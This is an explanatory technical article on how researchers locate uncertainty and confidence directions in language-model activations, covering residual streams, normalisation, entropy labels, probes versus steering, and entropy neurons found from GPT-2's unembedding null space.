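# Uncertainty and confidence directions in the residual stream of language models

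## How a language model's internal state becomes a probability distribution

An uncertainty direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to how uncertain the model's output is. The activations are the model's intermediate results, stored as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Measuring how far a vector extends along a direction gives a single number. If that number is high when an answer is likely to be wrong, or when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, anyone with access to the activations can use it to estimate the output's reliability while the model runs.

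Reading a model's uncertainty from its internal state is attractive in practice because it takes little computation. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that many existing estimates of uncertainty need repeated answers to the same question or a separately trained component. Asking the model how sure it is also takes little computation, but the replies are often overconfident. Studying the internal state could also help explain why, on question-answering tasks, the probabilities that language models give to their answers roughly match how often those answers are right. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether models contain dedicated mechanisms that maintain this match. Both lines of work use the same few steps of transformer arithmetic.

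### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To produce longer text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still favour for experiments because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

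Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding turns each token into a vector of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small), and a stack of blocks then adds to that vector. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). The attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side and bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, while the MLP layer processes each token position on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as a residual stream, through which all the layers communicate. At any token position, the state after the last block is

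h = token embedding + sum of all attention-head writes + sum of all MLP writes.

Each component reads from the residual stream through a linear map and writes back by addition, and the stream itself does no computation. Whatever an early layer writes therefore stays there for later layers unless some component writes its negative.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. No single entry of the vector therefore has to mean anything in particular, and a quantity of interest may lie along any combination of entries, which is why this literature talks about directions. A single MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so components have to share the space, and one should not expect a direction to carry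 only one signal.

A neuron, in this setting, is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. The layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the normalised stream, the W's and b's are learned weights and biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Neuron i has an activation n_i, the i-th entry of σ(…), and an output weight vector w_out, the i-th column of W_out. Its contribution to the stream is the product n_i · w_out. Training fixes w_out, and only the number n_i changes from token to token, so a neuron can only move the stream back and forth along one line. That makes it possible to learn something about a neuron from its weights alone, before running any text through the model.

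### Normalisation, logits and entropy

Before the model turns the final state into probabilities, it rescales it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the d entries of h, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable. Their simpler version, which Llama and many later models adopted, divides by the root mean square of the entries (implementations again add a small ε):

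RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √((1/d) Σ h_j² + ε)

For a stream with just two entries, h = (3, 1), and γ set to 1, the root mean square is √5, about 2.24, and the normalised result is (1.34, 0.45). Doubling h to (6, 2) gives the same result because the divisor doubles too, so normalisation removes the overall length. But the divisor depends on every entry. Adding 3 to the second entry, giving (3, 4), lowers the first entry of the result from 1.34 to 0.85, even though that entry of h has not changed. The final-layer units called entropy neurons work mainly through this side effect.

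The unembedding matrix W_U then maps the normalised state to one score per token, the logit. It has a row for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit z_i is the dot product of row i with the normalised state. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the next-token entropy condenses the spread of those probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0.

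| Token | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.60 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 62.99 | 1 (before rounding) | 0.44 |

The entropy is 0.44 nats. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability and ln 3, about 1.10, if all three were equally likely. The maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is about 10.8 nats. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but scaling the logits does. Halving them from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0) changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and raises the entropy to 0.83 nats. The tokens stay in the same order, but the distribution is much less sharp.

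Each step from the internal state to the output distribution discards information. Summing the components' outputs hides which component contributed what, normalisation removes the vector's length, and softmax removes any shift common to all logits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the lost information matters for uncertainty by training small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, features of the output distribution and of sampled answers gave 0.929, and adding features of the hidden state raised this to 0.965. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the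 same addition raised the score only from 0.899 to 0.907. The internal state therefore holds some information about correctness that such classifiers cannot get from the output, but the gain in these tests was modest, and the case for looking inside rests at least as much on saving computation and understanding the mechanism.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector u of length 1 in the residual stream. The projection of an activation h onto u is the dot product u · h. With h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

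Two ways of changing this number recur throughout the literature. Steering adds a multiple of the direction u to h while the model runs. For example, h + 2u is (4.2, 2.6), whose projection on u is 4.6. Projection removal subtracts the part of h that lies along u, giving (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The result has zero projection on u, and the part of h at right angles to u is unchanged.

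Several directions together span a subspace, and projecting onto it gives several numbers instead of one. For example, Braun and colleagues built U-Space from four directions, each for a different source of uncertainty, such as ambiguity or conflicting evidence. Some properties need more than one dimension. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which a single direction can't capture.

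Reading from the residual stream and writing to it use different kinds of vectors, even though a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, illustrate the difference with a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A vector v added to the stream becomes Av, but a vector w used to read from it must become A⁻ᵀw to keep the reading w · h unchanged. The two rules agree when A is a rotation but not in general, so using a probe's weights as a steering vector requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

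### Decodable, steerable, used

Papers about directions make three claims that readers, and sometimes authors, run together:

- **Decodable:** one can predict the quantity from the activation's projection on the direction.
- **Steerable:** changing the projection changes the model's behaviour.
- **Used:** on ordinary inputs, the model's own computation runs through the value along that direction.

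A toy network by Makelov and colleagues, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits, shows the difference between directions one can decode from, directions one can steer with, and directions the network uses to compute its output. The network receives a number x, writes it into a three-dimensional state along (1, 0, 1), and computes its output by reading the state along (0, 2, 1). For input x, the state is (x, 0, x) and the output is x. The first coordinate always equals x, so one can decode the input from it perfectly, but it has no effect on the output. The second coordinate is always 0, so one cannot decode x from it, but raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. On natural inputs, the output comes entirely from the third coordinate.

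The direction halfway between the first two coordinates, (1, 1, 0)/√2, passes a decoding test because the state's projection onto it rises and falls with x. To test steering, we run the network on x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and replace the component along this direction with its value from a run on x = 3. The state becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as it would if the direction held the input. The direction therefore passes the steering test too, even though the network does not use it, because the intervention activates a dormant pathway.

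Real models show milder versions of the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe, a linear classifier on activations, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to get 16,384 candidate features. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly each affected the difference between the model's True and False logits. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, even though this changed the probe's output far more than deleting the shared features did. Deleting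 random sets flipped 1%.

The experiment weakens the case for inferring a mechanism from the probe's weights, though it covers only one layer of one model, prompted to answer falsely. The probe still has value because the authors started from a direction with a known effect on behaviour.

Successfully steering a model with a vector does not establish that the vector is the model's own variable, since many different vectors may have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for five traits and two model families, that adding orthogonal perturbations to a steering vector can leave the resulting behaviour indistinguishable from the original. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accordingly treats a working steering vector only as a means of control. The best direction for control may also differ from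 the best direction for detection. Deleting the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts also removes a model's refusals, but for made-up answers about non-existent entities, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the two directions differ.

Braun and colleagues report that pushing activations along their uncertainty directions makes models hesitate even on simple questions. They present this as causal evidence that the directions capture representations that shape behaviour. The result is good evidence that the directions can be used to steer models, but testing whether models rely on them without intervention requires a different experiment.

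### Linearity as a working assumption

Research on uncertainty directions relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, a large share of which assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. Findings such as the circular representation of the days of the week contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is linear. The weak form, that some features are linear, has many supporting examples but is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted as one of the nonlinear features. Linear methods are reasonable and easy to try, but one that works for sentiment may not work for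 uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset for each claim, and to state whether it concerns what one can decode or what the model uses. The choice of feature can determine the result. Linear probes on a model of the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. "Uncertainty" leaves at least as much room for choice, because it can mean the spread over next tokens, the spread over possible meanings or the chance that an answer is wrong, and a direction for one of these may not be a direction for another.

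## Deciding which kind of uncertainty to look for

To find a direction, researchers usually collect activations and label each one with a number that the direction should predict. The label determines what the direction means. Most of this work uses one of five kinds of label, which differ in meaning and in the resources needed to produce them.

### Five labels

Next-token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are at a single token position. It is the easiest label to collect, because one run of the model gives its value at every position in a text and it requires no answer key. A study has to specify the position, since in "The capital of France is Paris" the entropy just before "capital" differs from the entropy just before "Paris".

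The probability of the given answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question x and the answer tokens s_1, s_2 and so on that precede it:

p(answer | x) = p(s_1 | x) × p(s_2 | x, s_1) × … × p(s_N | x, s_1, …, s_{N−1})

Computing an answer's probability takes one run of the model over the question and answer together. Long answers tend to score lower because the token probabilities are multiplied. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a ten-token answer gets 0.35. Many researchers therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which gives both answers 0.9 per token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) noted in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction has little theoretical justification. It assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, but on trivia questions with short reference answers, a long reply may well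 be less certain.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same paper, measures the spread over meanings:

SE = −Σ_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the total probability of all answers with meaning c. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers sample several, group those that mean the same and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language-inference model to test for entailment, and it was right on 92.7% of the trivia answers they checked by hand.

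Suppose we ask a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and sample ten answers. Six mean Paris, three mean Athens and one means London. If we take each group's share as its probability,

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. That is the maximum for ten samples, even if the model could produce more than ten meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) explains that counting groups in a small sample underestimates the true entropy.

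Counting is still convenient because it needs only the text of the answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that counting worked about as well as weighting the groups by the model's own probabilities. Most of the computation goes into generating ten answers to each question, since the up to 45 pairwise comparisons run on a much smaller model. Grouping can also go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in different groups, so the model looked uncertain about a date it had given consistently.

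The correctness label is 1 if the answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. It requires questions with known answers and a way to decide whether two answers agree, such as exact string matching, an inference model or another language model acting as judge. Unlike the other four labels, it depends on facts outside the model. It also includes the grader's mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded by exact match because a grader's errors can depend on the length of an answer, and a confidence score that also tracks length would then score higher by predicting those errors.

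Stated confidence is the model's reply when asked directly how confident it is. The reply is either a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researcher must convert to a number. This method requires one short extra reply and works through any chat interface, but the stated figure is often higher than the token probability. For a related measure, P(True), the researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to the token "True", rather than a confidence it states.

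### Where the labels disagree

If you ask a model to name a fruit, it spreads its probability over apple, banana, mango and many others. Next-token entropy is high, and so is semantic entropy, because the answers differ in meaning. But all of these answers are correct, and the model isn't missing any knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that, across question sets, correct answers received higher uncertainty scores when a question had several right answers than when it had only one. These higher scores made the correct answers harder to distinguish from errors.

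The labels also differ in whether they count different wordings of the same answer as uncertainty. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". If a model writes each with probability 0.5, the entropy over wordings is 0.69 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0 because both mean the same thing. Semantic entropy predicted errors better in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped answers.

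Semantic entropy is least useful when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error and require 15 random samples to agree in meaning with the model's most probable answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the samples varied, each mixed with correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, the scores were:

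| Detector | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the given answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because samples that agree have no spread to measure. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's own hidden states do not hold enough signal to detect these errors, and adding a second model's hidden states did raise the probe's score from 0.79 to 0.87. But 0.79 is still far above chance, so the model's own hidden states separate many repeated errors from correct answers when resampling cannot. This is a good reason to fit a direction to correctness instead of semantic entropy if the aim is to catch errors.

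Self-consistent errors are unlikely to disappear as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights fixed, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. Reasoning raised this rate on all five benchmarks for both models. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. In that model, a higher answer probability predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with reasoning on, so a direction fitted to answer probability in one mode could mislead anyone who reads it as confidence in the other.

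Training affects how well agreement among samples indicates correctness. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated over meanings on question-answering tasks. Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning break this calibration. They theorize that it emerges when a model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. If so, a base model's activations at the end of the question should already carry information about how its answers will vary.

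### Lack of knowledge and several right answers

The fruit question and an obscure factual question can produce the same entropy for different reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information or training could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model knows, because several continuations are right or the outcome is random. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra training data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% accuracy. In language, aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from questions that leave something unspecified. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) contrasts "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name a sport, with a well-defined question about a niche fact.

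There is a standard way to split the total entropy of an output y into the two kinds. It treats the model's weights θ as uncertain and considers many plausible settings of them:

H[y | x] = E_θ[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The expectation is the average entropy within each setting of the weights, which is the aleatoric part. The mutual information I measures how much the predictions differ between settings, which is the epistemic part. For example, there might be two equally plausible settings and a question with two possible answers, A and B. If one setting gives A probability 1 and the other gives B probability 1, the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is epistemic. If both settings give A and B probability 0.5, the total is the same, but all of it is aleatoric.

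The formula is awkward to apply to a large language model because researchers normally have one set of weights and cannot afford to train many. With only one set, the disagreement term is zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore treats semantic entropy as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty over meanings. But if a model guesses among three cities because it never learned the answer, most people would call its uncertainty epistemic. Which label applies depends on whether one is asking about this fixed model or about what a better-informed model could do.

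The kind of uncertainty also depends on the available input. The championship question is ambiguous on its own but may have one answer if the user mentioned cricket two messages earlier. Liang and colleagues stress that the boundary between the two kinds depends on which inputs, outputs and models are considered. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, argues that the two-way division is unhelpful for systems that interact with people over many turns.

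The distinction still matters when choosing training data for finding directions, because a probe fitted to entropy on a mixture of ambiguous and difficult questions may learn either property, or some combination. Ambiguity also does not reliably raise entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* reports that models often settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently, so their uncertainty scores stay lower than on wrong answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about ambiguity improved error prediction from uncertainty scores in every setting tested. A researcher who wants a direction for missing knowledge should therefore use questions with a single right answer, or label ambiguity separately. One way to label it, described in *From Answers to Interpretations*, is to estimate ambiguity from the plausible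 readings of a question without generating any answers.

### Four places to observe uncertainty

After choosing a label to predict, a researcher must still choose where in the model to read the prediction. Liang and colleagues' survey of uncertainty methods distinguishes four observation points: the updates that individual components write to the residual stream, the hidden state, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each point after the first can be computed from the one before it. The transformer arithmetic described earlier connects the first three, and grouping the answers by meaning gives the fourth.

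Liang and colleagues argue that this orders the four points by how much information they contain, because each step discards some. Suppose two hidden states produce identical token probabilities, but one accompanies a correct answer and the other a wrong one. No method that uses only the probabilities can distinguish them. The argument holds exactly for predicting a single token. But a distribution over meanings involves whole answers, which the model writes over many positions, so no single hidden state necessarily determines it.

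The PopQA scores reported earlier come from their test of this ordering. They drew 3,000 questions from each of three datasets, took each model's most probable answer as the one to grade, and sampled 20 more for the semantic features. They then trained classifiers on four sets of features, where each set contained all the features of the previous one. The AUROC for predicting correctness on the trivia dataset TriviaQA was:

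| Features | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 |

The scores rise in the predicted order, but mostly by small amounts. On MMLU, where the model only picks a letter, all four scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen model lay between 0.796 and 0.807. On PopQA, adding the component updates even lowered that model's score, from 0.965 to 0.960. A larger set of features cannot contain less information, so the drop shows that a classifier may be unable to use information that is present. The feature sets accumulate, so the classifier that scored 0.908 in the table used the results of the 20 samples as well as the hidden states.

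In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the hidden state helped most with detecting confident errors, which are the hardest to detect from token probabilities. Liang and colleagues also isolated the part of the final answer token's hidden state that the unembedding matrix expresses most weakly. It covered 145 of the model's 3,584 dimensions but held 22% of the state's squared length. A probe on this part alone predicted correctness well, but including it in a probe on the rest of the state hardly improved prediction. Directions that barely affect the logits therefore carry information about correctness, but in this test almost all of that information was also available from the rest of the state.

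### What decoding entropy can show

Next-token entropy needs care as a label because it is a fixed function of the final residual state. A flexible enough classifier trained on that state can learn the function, so the classifier's success would show little about whether the model represents its own uncertainty.

If a linear probe can read entropy from a real model's state, that shows something about how the state is organised, because the output formula does not guarantee that a linear readout will work. Suppose a model has two possible tokens with logits x and −x, where x is a single number in the state, and leave out normalisation. At x = 0 the tokens are equally likely and the entropy is 0.69 nats, while at x = 2 and x = −2 it is 0.09 nats. The entropy depends entirely on x, but no linear function of x can match it because it peaks at x = 0 and falls on both sides. For a linear probe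 to work here, the state would need another entry that varies with the entropy itself.

The layer at which a probe works also matters. If a linear probe at a middle layer can predict how spread out the next-token distribution will be, that information is available before much of the computation that determines the next token. However, the probe may only be identifying the current word, since some words have predictable successors. It should therefore at least outperform a predictor that uses only that word.

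Semantic entropy and correctness do not follow from one next-token distribution in this way. Predicting either from a single hidden state, as semantic entropy probes do for the spread over meanings, is a substantive result even at the last layer. Each label still leaves room for a probe to succeed for the wrong reason:

| Label | Question it answers | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | How widely does the next-token prediction spread? | Several good continuations |
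| Probability of the given answer | How likely was the model to write exactly this text? | Length and alternative wordings |
| Semantic entropy | How much do sampled answers differ in meaning? | Several right answers, or one repeated error |
| Correctness | Does the answer agree with the reference? | Grading errors |
| Stated confidence | What confidence does the model report when asked? | General overconfidence |

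## Finding entropy neurons from a model's weights

The output of a neuron in a model's last MLP layer goes straight to the final normalisation and then to the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 models, a few of these neurons have a direct effect on the logits that is close to zero, even though their output weights are among the largest in the model.

The large weights of entropy neurons are puzzling because developers commonly train language models with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A weight should stay large only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Entropy neurons change the length of the residual stream, which changes how sharp the output distribution is. Researchers can find candidates from the weights alone.

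### How researchers came across them

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed such neurons while building a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. The output vectors (w_out) of these neurons had exceptionally large norms, but passing them through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix gave token distributions close to uniform.

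Katz and Belinkov inferred that the neurons do not change the final probabilities much. They guessed that the neurons add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, and named them regularization neurons. They did not test this guess by intervening on the neurons.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron by a different method. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, they expected neurons with large norms to be important, so they examined the largest. Most responded to the special token that marks the beginning of a text. But the neuron with the 15th largest norm in one GPT-2 Medium model, number 945 in the last layer, had the most even effect across the vocabulary of any neuron in the model, and its direct contribution to every logit was tiny.

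They suspected that the neuron works through LayerNorm and has an effect like that of raising the sampling temperature. All the logits are divided by the temperature before softmax, so a temperature of 2 halves them. To test their hypothesis, they fixed the neuron's activation at one value for every input, then repeated the experiment with other values. They did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any with an unusually large norm or an unusually even effect on the logits.

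As the suspected neuron's activation increased, LayerNorm's divisor grew sharply and the output's entropy rose, but the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. The model's prediction loss rose or fell depending on how over- or underconfident it had been beforehand, as expected if the neuron only flattens the output distribution.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction. The cosine similarity between the two output vectors was −0.886, where −1 means exactly opposite. Raising the second neuron's activation lowered the entropy. A GPT-2 Small model had an even more pronounced pair. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a hint that models might maintain one or more global uncertainty directions.

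The authors note that holding a neuron at an artificial value shows what it can do to the output, but not necessarily what it does on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, so they thought the full mechanism might be more complicated.

### Changing the entropy through the length

Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps a small set of residual stream directions almost to zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively along those directions. This set is called the effective null space. A matrix's null space contains the vectors it maps to exactly zero, and "effective" means that vectors it maps almost to zero also count.

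Writing to this space has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation scales down everything else in the stream.

Suppose the residual stream of the three-token model with logits (4, 2, 0) has two entries and the final state is (10, 0), with length 10. RMSNorm divides this state by its root mean square, 7.07, and gives (1.41, 0). Suppose also that the unembedding matrix multiplies the first entry by 2.83, 1.41 and 0 for the three tokens and ignores the second entry. The logits are then (4, 2, 0), and the entropy is 0.44 nats.

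If an entropy neuron now adds 17.3 to the second entry, the state becomes (10, 17.3), whose length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. The divisor doubles along with the length, so the normalised state is (0.71, 1.22). The second entry still doesn't affect the logits, but the first has halved, so the logits are now (2, 1, 0). The entropy rises to 0.83 nats, and the tokens keep their order.

In general, if the rest of the state has length L and the neuron adds a component of length a at right angles to it, the logits shrink by the factor

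L / √(L² + a²)

This is the same as sampling at temperature √(1 + a²/L²). With L = 10, writes of different sizes have the following effects:

| Length of the write | Length of the final state | Logits | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10.05 | (3.98, 1.99, 0) | 0.44 |
| 5 | 11.2 | (3.58, 1.79, 0) | 0.51 |
| 10 | 14.1 | (2.83, 1.41, 0) | 0.66 |
| 17.3 | 20.0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.83 |

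When a neuron's write is at right angles to the residual stream and a tenth as long, it barely changes the stream's length, because the squares of perpendicular lengths add. To have a noticeable effect, the write has to be comparable in length to the rest of the stream. That would explain why a neuron with no direct effect on the logits needs such large weights.

The calculation changes if the stream already has a component along the neuron's direction. If earlier layers have written 17.3 along it, a neuron that writes −17.3 cancels that component, so the length falls back to 10 and the entropy falls to 0.44. A neuron that lowers entropy can therefore use the same direction with the opposite sign. An entropy neuron can also lower entropy on inputs where the stream already points the other way. This may explain the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues saw, although they did not test it. Small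 writes also change the length more when they add to an existing component. Adding 1 to a component of 17.3 lengthens the state by about 4%, compared with 0.5% when the component starts at zero.

So we can tell from the weights which neurons write into the effective null space, but not whether a given neuron raises or lowers entropy, because that depends on what else is in the residual stream at the time.

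### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

Direct logit attribution is a standard way to attribute a model's prediction to its components. It divides each component's write by the normalisation divisor from the actual run, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. Because the final state is a sum of writes, these contributions add up to the model's logits, apart from constant terms.

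In the example, the entropy neuron's write is (0, 17.3), and its attributed contribution is 0 for all three tokens. The full logits of (2, 1, 0) are attributed to the rest of the model. The contributions add up to the correct logits, so the result doesn't show that anything is missing. But without the neuron, the logits would have been (4, 2, 0). The method misses this effect because the neuron changes the logits only through the divisor, which the method holds fixed at a value that already includes the neuron's write.

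Katz and Belinkov ran into a version of this problem. A nearly uniform distribution correctly indicates that a neuron favours no particular token, but the neuron may still change the output probabilities. The distribution comes from projecting the neuron's vector in isolation, and the effect appears only when normalisation divides that vector and everything else in the stream by the same number. Detecting the effect requires changing the neuron's activation and recomputing the normalisation, as ablation experiments do.

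### Searching the weights step by step

The search works on the last layer because neurons there can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. A neuron in an earlier layer could write into the unembedding matrix's effective null space and still influence the output, because later attention heads and MLPs can read from that space.

The first step is to simplify the matrices by folding LayerNorm's learned vectors γ and β into the unembedding. If ĥ is the state after centring and rescaling, then

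W_U (γ ⊙ ĥ + β) = (W_U diag(γ)) ĥ + W_U β

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product W_U diag(γ) takes the place of W_U in everything that follows. Skipping this step could produce the wrong null space, because γ may shrink a direction that W_U on its own would pass on strongly.

One then subtracts from each column of the new matrix its average over the vocabulary. This removes any shift common to all logits, which softmax would ignore anyway. For LayerNorm models, one also subtracts from each w_out the mean of its entries, since LayerNorm removes that mean. Llama models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract a mean, so their w_out vectors should stay as they are.

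Next, compute a score that Stolfo and colleagues call LogitVar for each neuron:

LogitVar(w_out) = Var_t [ (w_U^(t) · w_out) / (‖w_U^(t)‖ ‖w_out‖) ]

Here w_U^(t) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and the token's row, so the lengths of the two vectors don't affect it. For three tokens, cosines of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 give a LogitVar of 0.06, and the neuron promotes the first token at the expense of the third. Cosines of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 give less than 0.0001. Three cosines of 0.3 give exactly 0. In that case the neuron pushes all three tokens the same way, and softmax cancels most of the push if their rows are about equally long.

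To locate the effective null space, take the singular value decomposition of the processed unembedding matrix:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, v_1 to v_d, are orthogonal unit vectors that span the residual stream. Each v_j has a singular value σ_j on the diagonal of Σ. Moving the normalised state by 1 along v_j changes the logits by a vector of length σ_j. The columns are ordered from the largest effect on the logits to the smallest.

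GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to near zero around index 755, and they treated the last 12 directions as the effective null space. This is surprising because a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 50,257 could give every direction a visible effect. They suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, contributes to the drop.

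With the bottom k directions collected in a matrix V_0, the share of a neuron's output vector that lies in the effective null space is

ρ = ‖V_0ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

If w_out is (3, 4, 12) and the null space is the third coordinate axis, w_out has length 13 and ρ is 12/13, or about 0.92. The part of w_out outside the null space has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is about 0.38 of the total length. The squares of these two fractions sum to 1, so the fractions themselves sum to more than 1. A neuron with a ρ of 0.92 can still have a visible direct effect on the logits if its norm is large.

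Finally, plot LogitVar against ρ and select the neurons that combine a low LogitVar with a high ρ. The two scores overlap a good deal, as one can see by writing the neuron's total effect on the logits in terms of the singular directions:

‖W_U w_out‖² = Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · w_out)²

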